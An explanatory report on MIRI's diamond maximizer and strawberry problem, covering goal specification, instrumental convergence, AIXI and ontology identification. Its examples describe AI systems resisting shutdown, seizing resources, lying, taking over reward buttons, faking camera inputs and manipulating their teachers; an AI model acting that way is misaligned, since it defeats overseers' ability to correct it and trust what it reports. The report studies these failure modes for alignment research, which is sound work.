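# The diamond maximizer and the strawberry problem as test goals for AI alignment

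## Why researchers wanted a goal simpler than human values

The diamond maximizer and the strawberry problem are two thought experiments in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what their designers mean them to do. The diamond task is to specify, given unlimited computing power, an agent that makes as much diamond as is physically possible. The strawberry task is to get an AI to place two strawberries on a plate, identical at the level of cells but not of molecules, and then do nothing else. Both tasks come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the long-term theory of making very capable AI safe, and mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher there. They were meant to answer the narrow question of whether anyone would know how to make an AI pursue a goal if the goal were simple.

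### What it means for an AI to have a goal

Observers can often predict where a goal-directed system will end up without being able to predict its steps. In a 2018 podcast conversation that MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*, Yudkowsky gave the example of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Spectators could not predict its next move, or they would have played as well as it did, but they could predict that it would win. He described goals in general the same way, saying that if all possible outcomes are ranked from worst to best, a system achieves its goals to the extent that it pushes what actually happens up the ranking.

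Researchers usually formalize the pursuit of a goal with two components. A utility function assigns a number U(*o*) to each possible outcome *o*, and a world model represents the agent's surroundings and predicts what will happen. For each action *a*, the agent uses the world model to estimate the probability P(*o* | *a*) of each outcome, then computes the action's expected utility, Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*). It takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the utility is tonnes of diamond, and the agent can either open a mine that has a 50 percent chance of yielding thirty tonnes and otherwise yields nothing, or use a factory press that yields ten tonnes for certain. The mine scores 0.5 × 30 = 15 and the press scores 10, so the agent opens the mine.

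In this picture, a smarter agent has better probabilities and searches through more actions, but getting smarter does not change U. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he wrote that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal.

The utility function here scores states of the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* uses "goal" in the same sense and distinguishes it from the reward signal that a reinforcement learner (an AI trained by rewards) maximizes, because such a learner might seize control of the signal and ignore the world. Modern neural networks fit this picture only loosely. Their engineers adjust millions or billions of numerical weights until the behaviour looks right, and nobody writes down a utility function. Researchers disagree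 about whether such a network has a goal that can be separated from the rest of it, and much of the later argument about diamonds depends on the answer.

### The trouble with "do what humans want"

MIRI's researchers thought human values, the obvious goal for a powerful AI, were a bad place to start because of a thesis they call the complexity of value, which holds that what humans care about has no short description. People want happiness, but also freedom, fairness, novelty and the company of particular other people, and nobody has managed to write down how they trade these off. Leaving out one value can have very bad results. In Yudkowsky's well-known example, an AI that had absorbed every human value except the dislike of repetition might fill the future with one excellent experience, replayed forever.

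Suppose engineers told an AI to do what humans want and the result was terrible. They might have described human wants incorrectly, or the AI might have pursued something other than what they described. The engineers could not easily tell which, and they might not even agree that the result was terrible, since people disagree about what is good.

A goal defined by counting atoms avoids most of the difficulty of specifying human values. In the MIRI technical report *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Nate Soares (2015) remarked that it is quite hard to say what terms human goals are specified in at all, and chose diamond "to leave aside problems of philosophy". Most chemists would accept a definition of diamond in terms of carbon atoms and their bonds. Yudkowsky concluded that if nobody can say how to build an agent that maximizes diamond, the complexity of value cannot be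 the whole explanation for why alignment is hard. A solution for diamond would still leave human values to be described.

### Choosing a goal and pointing an AI at it

Both tasks separate the question of what goal an AI should have from the question of how to make it pursue a chosen goal. The second is what people mean by pointing an AI at a goal. MIRI's research agenda had already separated the two. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) distinguished three challenges: creating an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals, and making the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. They thought the first raised the most questions that researchers could work on right away. A later version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describes the aim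 of that work as an architecture that can "at least be aligned with some end goal".

"Some end goal" is a deliberately low bar. In the conversation with Harris, Yudkowsky distinguished a narrow kind of alignment, such as getting an AI to cure Alzheimer's disease without wrecking the rest of the world, from an ambitious kind, in which the AI does the right thing and brings about a happy intergalactic civilization. Both require the AI to actually be trying to achieve the intended goal.

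An example from robotics shows how pointing a system at a goal can fail even when the goal has no moral content. A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Arbital was a reference site where Yudkowsky published much of his alignment writing) passed on a story from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her group knew what it wanted, which was for a robot to put a block into a slot. They demonstrated the behaviour, trained the robot to recognize success, and then trained it to produce what it would recognize as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. The commenter acknowledged that this was an easy version of the problem and remembered that adding information about the positions of the robot's joints had fixed it.

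In 2022 Soares wrote that figuring out how to aim an AGI at all (an artificial general intelligence, able to learn and act across domains as people do) seemed harder than figuring out where to aim it. He agreed that trying to spell out the nature of goodness by hand was doomed, but he thought it was unnecessary, because one could instead specify a process for working out what humans value, and the first AGIs should in any case get simple, limited goals. He also set a low bar for safety, following Yudkowsky in calling an AGI "safe" if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. In *AGI Ruin*, published the same year, Yudkowsky similarly wrote that by "difficult" he did not mean the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence with exact human values.

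Soares argues that aiming an AI is harder than making it capable. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so training in almost any rich environment moves a system toward general ability. But that ability can serve many different goals, and no comparable force pushes the system toward the one its trainers chose. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimized our ancestors only for spreading their genes, yet humans used the resulting general intelligence to invent condoms. People understand what evolution selected for, but that understanding doesn't motivate them to pursue it.

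Evolution shows that optimizing hard for X can produce an intelligence that doesn't pursue X, but it is a single case, and natural selection had no foresight. Soares granted that human engineers have a better chance than evolution had because they can anticipate the problem and adjust the training, but he said that current proposals for doing so did not seem hopeful to him. A reader who finds the proposals more promising can accept the evolutionary account and still reject his ranking of the two problems.

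### Why a harmless goal can still be dangerous

Simplifying the goal does not make the AI safe, because very different goals tend to require the same means, a pattern called instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only instruction is to bring the coffee. No one has given it a survival instinct but, as Russell puts it, "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead", so a clever enough robot that cares only about the coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

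Soares and Fallenstein, citing earlier work by Steve Omohundro, noted that more resources help with nearly all goals, so a superintelligent agent would by default have an incentive to take resources that people are using. Yudkowsky listed goals that all call for efficient use of energy, including making paperclips, building giant diamonds, putting out the stars as fast as possible, and keeping them burning as long as possible. Deception is also a common means to different goals. For example, a con artist who wants only money and gets no pleasure from lying will still lie to get it.

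The diamond maximizer is a different thought experiment from the paperclip maximizer, the best-known in the field, though the two are easy to confuse. The paperclip maximizer is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. As far as Yudkowsky knew, he was the first to use the example, on an old mailing list, though he allowed that it might have been Bostrom. He was answering people who felt that humans had no business constraining minds smarter than their own, since whatever such minds made would surely be worthwhile. He replied that an AI could end up with a more or less random utility function, whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. Retellings turned this into a story about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. Yudkowsky disliked that version because it suggests that the danger lies in someone foolishly asking for paperclips,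 which nobody did in the original.

The paperclip maximizer illustrates the danger of what people might get if they failed to point an AI at anything in particular, while the diamond maximizer is a task for designers, who have to explain how their program would produce diamond specifically and not some substitute. An agent that filled the galaxy with paperclips would be a failed diamond maximizer. Running a successful one would also be a disaster, for the reasons just given, and nobody proposes doing it. An AI that passed the strawberry test, by contrast, would leave the world unchanged apart from the strawberries.

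### Where the two tasks came from

Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer*, posted on Arbital in April 2015, poses the open problem of describing a program that, on a large enough computer, would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented that it was a good example to have at hand, but doubted that it was much easier than what people really care about.

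Diamond had been used as an example before that. In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein asked readers to imagine rating a system by how much diamond its environment contains after it has acted. They wanted to show how hard it is to connect a goal stated in atoms to a world model that may not be built out of atoms. For details, they referred to Soares's report on realistic world models, which MIRI released on 22 January 2015. That report contains an explicit diamond score. Both documents use the amount of diamond to grade an agent, while Yudkowsky's page called for an agent that makes as much diamond as possible.

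The strawberry problem took shape more gradually. Yudkowsky was already using strawberries as his usual example in April 2016. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016) asks how to teach an AI about strawberries when its only input is pixels from a webcam, and *Goal-concept identification* (Yudkowsky) deals with how to ask for a strawberry and not get a plastic one. Neither page covers side effects. Other examples illustrated the requirement that an AI do one job and stop. One, on Arbital, was the task of painting all the cars on Earth pink without going on to fill the galaxies with tiny pink cars. Soares used the example of filling a cauldron in a talk at Google, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*.

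The Harris conversation, which MIRI published on 28 February 2018, seems to contain the earliest published statement of the strawberry task. Yudkowsky asked for two strawberries identical down to the cellular level, which is clearly physically possible but would require the AI to invent new biotechnology. He thought that getting them onto a plate without destroying the universe was "90% of the work, if not 99%" of alignment. Soares's 2022 restatement adds "and then do nothing else", a stricter requirement, since an AI could avoid destroying the universe and still do much more than make strawberries.

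Some people doubt that pointing an AI at an arbitrary goal is a sensible aim. The main dissent covered in this report comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. It holds that people and trained neural networks pick up many separate influences on their decisions ("shards") rather than starting from a single utility function. Each shard is active in certain situations and steers toward a certain kind of outcome. The theory's proponents hope to align AI by guiding how shards form.

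Pope said on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that he somewhat doubted any process exists for aligning an AI to an arbitrary goal. He agrees with Soares and Yudkowsky that a system's training target does not simply become its goal. GPT-4, he noted, was trained to minimize its prediction errors but doesn't have minimizing them as a goal. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that someone must learn to install a chosen goal. Pope would rather copy, as closely as possible, the process by which humans come to have values, because this may carry over aspects of those values that nobody knew to ask for. If he is right, a test that leaves out human values also leaves out much of what his method relies on.

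## What exactly the diamond maximizer problem asks

Describing a program that makes as much diamond as possible is a fair test only if everyone agrees on what counts as diamond. Yudkowsky's 2015 Arbital page measures diamond by counting atoms and bonds, so two people given the same complete description of a world would score it the same.

### The definition as a formula

On Yudkowsky's definition, a carbon atom counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds (bonds in which atoms share electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The score belongs to a "universal history", meaning everything that happens in a universe from beginning to end, and it equals the total time that all the carbon atoms in that history spend with four such bonds. He put this in words. As a formula, it is

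U(*h*) = Σᵢ ∫ *b*ᵢ(τ) dτ

Here *h* is the history, and the sum runs over every carbon atom *i* in it. The function *b*ᵢ(τ) equals 1 when atom *i* has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms, and 0 otherwise. The integral covers the atom's whole existence, and τ is the time on a clock that travels with the atom. Yudkowsky calls this quantity the Minkowskian interval, a term from the geometry of special relativity. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about how long a fast-moving diamond lasted, but they agree on the time its own clock showed, so the score is the same for all of them. An atom bonded this way and moving at 60 percent of the speed of light adds only 0.8 seconds to the score for each second that passes for someone standing still.

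A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms, so keeping it for a year adds roughly 3 × 10²⁹ atom-seconds to the score. Because the formula adds up time, a slow plan can outscore a quick one. Suppose one plan makes a tonne of diamond today and then stops, while another spends ten years building factories and then makes a thousand tonnes. Over the first thousand years, the quick plan scores 1,000 tonne-years and the slow one 990,000. Yudkowsky did not address what happens if some diamond lasts forever. Its score would be infinite, and the agent could not compare two plans that both produced such a diamond. To avoid this, a designer would have to add a cut-off date or give less weight to the distant future.

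Yudkowsky's definition at first mistakenly required bonds to exactly three other carbon atoms, until a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked whether the number should be four. Carbon atoms in graphite have three such bonds, so an agent built to the first version would have tried to make as much graphite as possible.

### Hard cases

Some carbon atoms meet the definition without being part of what people would ordinarily call a diamond. A molecule of neopentane, a gas at room temperature, has five carbon atoms and twelve hydrogen atoms. The central carbon atom is bonded to the other four, so it counts. Each outer carbon atom is bonded to only one carbon atom and to three hydrogen atoms, so it doesn't count.

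Real diamond doesn't get a perfect score either, because its surface atoms have fewer than four carbon neighbours. The crystal's repeating unit is a cube 0.357 nanometres (billionths of a metre) along each edge. An ideal block *n* units along each edge, including the atoms on its faces, contains 8*n*³ + 6*n*² + 3*n* + 1 atoms, of which 8*n*³ − 6*n*² + 3*n* − 1 have four carbon neighbours. On a real diamond, the surface atoms pair up with each other or bond to hydrogen, but they still have fewer than four carbon neighbours.

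| Object | Carbon atoms | Atoms that count | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neopentane molecule | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Diamond cube, 1 unit along the edge | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| Diamond cube, 10 units (3.6 nanometres) | 8,631 | 7,429 | 86% |
| Diamond cube, 28 units (10 nanometres) | 180,405 | 170,995 | 95% |
| Diamond cube, 1 millimetre | about 1.8 × 10²⁰ | all but about 1 in 2 million | 99.99995% |

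A maximizer would therefore not stop at neopentane, because turning the same carbon into large diamonds multiplies the score by almost five. The same reasoning limits how far any other substitute could take the agent from its intended goal. Each carbon atom can add at most one second to the score per second, and a millimetre of diamond comes within one part in two million of that limit. Anything that beat diamond would also need nearly every atom to have four carbon neighbours.

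Hexagonal diamond stacks its atoms in a different order from ordinary diamond, but it counts in full because every interior atom still has four carbon neighbours. Some hard industrial coatings also consist largely of such atoms, with no regular lattice. An agent that found one of these materials easier to make than ordinary diamond would make it instead. Soares described diamond more loosely in 2022, as carbon atoms bound covalently in tetrahedral lattices, which excludes neopentane and the disordered coatings but still includes hexagonal diamond. That might disappoint someone who wanted gemstones, but it hardly matters for a test of whether people can point an AI at a goal, since a designer who cared could add a clause about crystal order.

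The definition excludes the crystallized carbon in the cores of some white dwarfs (the remnants of burnt-out stars), which newspapers call diamond. The pressure there is so high that the electrons no longer belong to particular atoms, so the carbon has no covalent bonds and doesn't count. A maximizer would have to keep its diamond in many separate bodies, because a large enough lump would break its bonds under its own weight.

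Yudkowsky left the precise meaning of "bound" to the reader, and said that any crisp definition would do if its maximum was something people would recognize as diamond. One awkward case is hexamethylbenzene. ZME Science reported that when Moritz Malischewski and colleagues in Berlin removed two electrons from this molecule, it rearranged into a five-sided pyramid. The carbon atom at the tip is bonded to six others, so it fails the requirement of exactly four. But each of the five carbon atoms around the base has four bonds to carbon: two to its neighbours in the ring, one to the tip, and one to an atom outside the ring. If the weak bonds to the tip count, five of the molecule's twelve carbon atoms are "diamond", a larger share than in neopentane but far smaller than in a diamond crystal.

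Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* asks whether a diamond maximizer that had just discovered neutrons should count carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier. Yudkowsky's definition counts it. But carbon-14 is radioactive and turns into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,700 years. When an atom inside a crystal decays, it stops counting, and so do its four neighbours, because each now has only three carbon atoms next to it. The agent would therefore have a reason to separate carbon-14 from the rest of its carbon.

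### Why the agent gets unlimited computing power

The problem assumes unlimited computing power in order to separate not knowing how to do something from not having a fast enough machine. Researchers call this method unbounded analysis, and the standard illustration, from the wiki article *Unbounded analysis*, is chess. In an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a person must be hiding inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess even in principle, because an opponent's reply, unlike a step in an arithmetical calculation, does not follow necessarily from what came before.

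In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess by searching every legal sequence of moves. The search is finite but far too long for any real computer, and no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Still, Shannon knew what a program would have to do to play perfect chess, which Poe did not. Yudkowsky claims that nobody yet knows the equivalent for maximizing diamond.

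MIRI chose its research problems in a similar way. In 2015 it said that it asks what it still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example with lots of computing power and very simple goals.

The computer in the diamond problem is finite but impossibly large. According to Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer*, clever engineering might get about 10¹⁰⁰ computations out of this universe, while 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ would require getting around proton decay and the second law of thermodynamics. A finite computer of that size serves much the same purpose as an infinite one and avoids some mathematical puzzles about infinity. It is also a physical object in the world, so the agent running on it could break it.

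Mistakes are easier to miss with this method because nobody can run the program. A designer can also assume away the problem they wanted to understand. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of an agent deciding whether to build a successor. The decision is easy if the agent can simulate the successor exactly, but then the successor has to be smaller than the agent, so the analysis doesn't show how an agent could sensibly trust something smarter than itself.

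### What the problem removes

Choosing diamond removes the complexity of value, since four bonds per atom is a short description. It is also meant to remove what Yudkowsky calls unforeseen maxima, where the highest-scoring option is something the designer never thought of and would hate. In a 2009 talk described in Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gains in compressing its sensory data, expecting this to lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would score higher by building devices that encrypt long runs of ones or zeros and then reveal the key. Each time, data that had looked random would suddenly compress to almost nothing.

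The proposal failed because Schmidhuber wanted art and science, and compression was only a proxy for them. The diamond formula specifies the goal itself. *Edge instantiation* (Yudkowsky, 2016) argues that if what people wanted were simple enough to specify in full, the most extreme way of maximizing it would be exactly what they wanted. So a diamond maximizer that dismantled the Earth for its carbon would be doing what its designers had specified.

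### What the problem keeps

Most of the remaining difficulties arise because the agent is part of the world it models. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compared the agent in the usual theory to a video game player, who acts on the game only through a controller and never has to think about their own body. The diamond maximizer's computer is made of the same matter as everything else. An agent that could not represent this fact might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen, which researchers call the anvil problem.

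Bensinger (2014) argued in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI has this flaw. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI as an idealized agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable explanation of its inputs and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. None of those explanations includes the possibility that its own future choices depend on a piece of hardware. Bensinger doubted that punishing AIXI for approaching danger would help, because it would learn about the punishments and not about death, and might jump off a cliff to check for a reward at the bottom. A commenter who had discussed the question with Hutter reported that Hutter thought the problem would not matter in practice, since the agent would use its camera to watch itself act and so form a model of its hardware.

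Being part of the world also makes it harder to define a choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take five dollars or ten and wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*", and takes the five if it finds one in which *x* is larger. Suppose it proved "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". It would then take the five, and the statement would be true, because in logic an "if" with a false condition is always true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable can also prove the statement itself. So the agent finds the proof and takes the five. This happens only if it searches for long enough, so here extra computing power makes the agent do worse.

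A diamond maximizer would want to improve itself and build other agents to help, and it would need good reason to believe that its improved self and those agents would want diamond too. Yudkowsky lists this as two problems, reflective stability (an agent's goal survives its own redesign) and building subagents.

Other agents create further difficulties. Someone who could predict the maximizer well and expected it to pay might threaten to burn diamonds, so its willingness to pay would cause the threat. Yudkowsky calls these Newcomblike problems, after a puzzle in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects a person to choose. Two diamond maximizers would still have to coordinate, even though they would want the same thing.

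The agent also faces logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that follow from what it already knows, such as a distant digit of π. Unlimited computing power would not remove all of this uncertainty, because an agent cannot fully simulate another agent that has an equally large computer and is simulating it in turn.

Researchers have made progress on several of these. Christiano suggested in a comment on Yudkowsky's page that it might be simpler to imagine a world full of reflective oracles, idealized machines that can answer questions about each other's behaviour. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) used reflective oracles to extend AIXI to agents that predict their own actions along with their inputs, and proved that such agents can form consistent predictions of one another.

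In their example, two copies of an AI each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other copy does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard game theory recommends defecting, while their agent treats its choice as evidence about its copy's and cooperates. This is evidential decision theory, not the logical decision theory that Yudkowsky thought necessary. Under logical decision theory, an agent reasons as if it were choosing the output of every copy of its decision procedure. The agents still pursue reward, so the work doesn't explain how to make one pursue diamond.

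Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent inside a universe can work out its laws, when the agent may not know in advance what kind of laws to expect. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel have proposed a formal theory of it, which Kosoy explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The theory builds on their earlier work on how an agent can learn when the true environment may not be among the possibilities it considers.

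Ontology identification is the problem of linking "diamond" to the right things in the agent's world model. Designers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of. Even if they do, they may not know how the agent's model represents carbon.

The difficulties Yudkowsky collected also appear in MIRI's research agenda, where Soares and Fallenstein gave separate headings to realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and reasoning about agents smarter than oneself.

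### The unreflective version

Yudkowsky also defined an easier problem, the unreflective diamond maximizer. The agent runs on a Cartesian hypercomputer, an infinitely powerful machine sealed off from the world except for its sensory inputs and its actions. The universe is causal, so the agent can treat its actions as causes, and it faces no Newcomblike problems.

| Difficulty | Diamond maximizer | Unreflective version |
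| --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity of value | removed | removed |
| Unforeseen maxima | removed | removed |
| Limited computing power | removed | removed |
| Anvil problem | kept | removed |
| Building successors that share the goal | kept | removed |
| Predictors and similar agents | kept | removed |
| Logical uncertainty | kept | removed |
| Naturalized induction | kept | mostly removed |
| Ontology identification | kept | kept |

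Yudkowsky thought it plausible that ontology identification was the main difficulty left. He still considered the problem unsolved, because a formula for diamond doesn't specify which parts of the program's model of the world are diamonds. The unreflective agent is deliberately unrealistic. A solution would be neither safe nor possible to build, but it would show that someone understood ontology identification.

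### Some diamond, pictures of diamond, and rewards for diamond

Making some diamond is much easier than maximizing it. Factories have pressed graphite into diamond since the 1950s, and a robot could run the press without any goal beyond its routine. A maximizer has to keep pursuing diamond in situations nobody planned for, and use any new ability to make more of it. Whether it would be enough to build an AI that merely makes a lot of diamond depends on the purpose of the test.

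A diamond maximizer also differs from an agent that wants its webcam to show diamonds. In Arbital's account of ontology identification, such an agent builds a helper that seizes the webcam and feeds it pictures of diamonds, so it could fully achieve its goal in a world with no diamond.

A reinforcement learner rewarded for diamond might seize control of its reward signal, even though this approach looks closer to the real goal. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of an AI that should put an apricot on a plate, where a person watching presses a reward button on seeing one there. A weak AI can get the reward only by supplying an apricot, but a more capable one could make a fake or take over the button. The same problem arises if a person presses a button whenever a diamond tester beeps. The count of rewards and the formula U(*h*) rise together until the agent has an easier way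 to get rewards, so its behaviour before then can't show which of the two it is pursuing.

Researchers already have the equivalent of Shannon's chess program for a reward-seeking agent. *Unbounded analysis* states that a simple program, given enough computing power, should behave superintelligently in pursuit of reward if the agent is sealed off from its environment and never modifies itself. The unreflective diamond problem is to find a similar program for an agent whose score is a fact about the outside world and never arrives through its inputs.

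## Why unlimited computing power does not solve the diamond problem

Unlimited computing power does not solve the unreflective diamond problem, because the agent would still need a rule for finding diamond in whatever it has learned. AIXI already pursues reward with unlimited computing power, and the obvious approach is to make it pursue diamond instead, but this fails without such a rule. On Arbital, Yudkowsky divided the difficulty into two parts.

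He called one half of the ontology identification problem unknown substrate, meaning that people may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. A programmer can define a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, and a proton as a bundle of quarks, but quarks may turn out to consist of something else. The other half is unknown representation. A programmer who knew exactly what diamonds were might still be unable to find them in the agent's world model, because the agent has arranged that data for its own use. Solving ontology identification means attaching the goal to the right things despite both problems.

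### How AIXI predicts and chooses

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI as working in cycles. In cycle *k*, it outputs an action aₖ, such as a limb movement, then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. At the start it knows nothing about its environment. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be turning its actions into its observations and rewards.

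Each program *q* starts with the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. A 10-bit program starts at 1/1,024, a 12-bit program at 1/4,096, and a 20-bit program at 1/1,048,576 (real candidates would be far longer). Suppose the 10-bit program predicts a dark camera image and a bright one arrives. AIXI discards that program. The 12-bit program still has 256 times the weight of the 20-bit one, and it keeps that advantage until one of them makes a mistake. AIXI learns only by discarding programs in this way. This prediction method comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who proved in 1978 that its forecasts converge to the true probabilities in any environment that a computer could simulate.

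Hutter's rule for choosing an action fits on one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The rule is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce a particular sequence of observations and rewards, given the agent's actions. This sum measures how likely that future is. The square brackets hold the total reward in that future, up to the last cycle *m*. The alternating maxima and sums cover the future one cycle at a time, averaging over what the environment might send and selecting AIXI's best action at every later step.

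According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent gets a higher expected reward than AIXI when the average covers all computable environments with these weights, though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, called its major drawback. Yudkowsky's discussion therefore often refers to AIXI-tl, a version that considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that run for less than time *t*. A large enough finite computer could run AIXI-tl.

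### Nothing in AIXI's programs has the label "diamond"

To turn AIXI into a diamond maximizer, a designer would replace the rewards in the square brackets with the diamond score U. The score would then have to be computable for every program *q* and every course of action. But AIXI's mathematics depends only on the programs' outputs, not on how they produce them. Hutter writes, "Any ontology is implicit in these programs."

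The designer can interpret the program's outputs, since they have to match the format of the camera data. But the program may simulate the world atom by atom without the designer knowing which bits stand for atoms, or whether any do. Soares thought it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds would have some part that roughly corresponds to atoms, though the correspondence might be convoluted and full of edge cases.

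Yudkowsky imagined a much less convenient program that simulates a large universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves, then gives that civilization a motive to predict the data from AIXI's camera. AIXI would keep the program if the civilization's predictions were good. To count diamonds with it, the designer's function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, decode its thoughts and locate its concept of diamond, if it had one. Even that would work only if the civilization had already figured out how much diamond there was in AIXI's world.

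Unlimited computing power in one respect makes diamonds harder to find in an agent's model of the world. AIXI weights programs by their length and ignores their running time, so a short program that simulates every particle can get more weight than a longer one that takes shortcuts. An agent with a small computer would have to summarize, and "diamond" is a useful summary of a great many atoms, but a simulation of every particle doesn't need the concept.

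Designers can still define a goal in terms of what AIXI senses, but an agent that wants its webcam to show diamonds can achieve this with a photograph. Soares argues that better sensors only make the easiest fake harder to produce. Such an agent does what its designers wanted only if that is the easiest way to get the right inputs.

Search processes much weaker than AIXI already find shortcuts their designers overlooked. Soares cites a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that oscillates. The search found a design that used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified the oscillating signals of nearby computers. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, and listed manipulating or threatening its teacher for more reward among the behaviours people should investigate before letting it loose.

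Dropping AIXI's reward channel does not solve the diamond problem. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI to a much wider class of goals, partly because a goal that the user can specify might be useful for alignment. Their agent can maximize any continuous utility function, roughly one whose value can be approximated as closely as desired from a long enough beginning of the agent's life. But the function still scores histories, which are sequences of actions and inputs, so a designer who can use it to rate a sequence of camera images has no direct way to rate a world.

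Because a history includes the agent's own actions, the utility function could penalize any history in which the agent tapes a photograph over the lens. More generally, the function could return the best estimate of how much diamond exists, given everything the agent has done and seen. Such a function is mathematically legitimate, but to write it, the designer would need a program that builds a model of the world from the inputs and then counts the diamonds in the model. The designer would therefore still have to solve ontology identification.

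### AIXI-atomic

If arbitrary programs are unreadable, a designer might allow only hypotheses in a format that people can read. Yudkowsky worked through an agent of this kind, which he called AIXI-atomic. Its hypotheses are all simulations of universes built from classical atoms, as physicists pictured them around 1900, before they knew about nuclei or quantum mechanics. Every simulation describes each atom by a type number, which is 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. To measure the amount of diamond, the utility function only has to count the type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms.

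Yudkowsky made two simplifying assumptions to make the design workable. The first was needed because classical physics gets some everyday phenomena wrong. For example, it predicts that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths (the "ultraviolet catastrophe"). He therefore supposed that the programmers had patched the rules until they matched everything anyone had observed. The second was needed because the agent must locate itself in each simulated universe. He supposed that each one contains exactly one hypercomputer, and that AIXI-atomic knows how simulated light falling on its webcam turns into data. This second assumption removes most of the problem of naturalized induction.

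The agent then works much as AIXI does. It gives each atomic universe a starting probability and updates the probabilities as camera data comes in. To choose an action, it simulates the universes forward, counts the diamond in each, and takes the action with the highest expected amount.

In a universe made of classical atoms, this agent would be a diamond maximizer. In ours, it would eventually see the results of an experiment in nuclear or quantum physics that the patched rules did not predict. A human physicist would conclude that atoms have parts, but AIXI-atomic cannot, because none of its hypotheses contains anything smaller than an atom. It has to find a universe of classical atoms that would send the same data to its webcam. Yudkowsky argued that the simplest such universe contains an enormous computer that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam.

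The giant-computer explanation sounds silly, but a rough count of bits shows why it would still be favored. The main alternative is that ordinary atoms happened to start out in just the right places to produce each strange result. Suppose that specifying one such coincidence takes 10 bits, and that describing the giant computer and its quantum program takes 200,000 bits. The computer explanation is longer at first, but after 20,000 measurements the two are equally long. Each later measurement adds 10 bits to the coincidence explanation and none to the computer explanation, which multiplies the odds in favor of the computer by 1,024.

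Once AIXI-atomic accepts the hypothesis that our universe runs on a giant computer, its goal no longer concerns anything in our world. Under that hypothesis, the diamonds its robots dig up are patterns in the computer's memory, and they don't give any type-6 atom four type-6 neighbours. Diamond that counts toward the goal could exist only in the atomic universe outside the computer, so the agent chooses its actions for whatever effect they might have there and has no reason to fill our universe with diamond. Yudkowsky thought it was not obvious what behaviour this would produce. Perhaps the agent would try to send signals to the computer's imaginary operators.

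Yudkowsky pointed out that AIXI-atomic acts exactly like an agent that believes in quantum physics but cares only about carbon atoms with no parts. An agent chooses by comparing the expected utilities of its actions, so only the differences between actions matter. If a hypothesis gives every action the same utility, it adds the same amount to every total and has no influence on the choice. (This takes for granted that the agent's choice does not change how probable the hypothesis is.)

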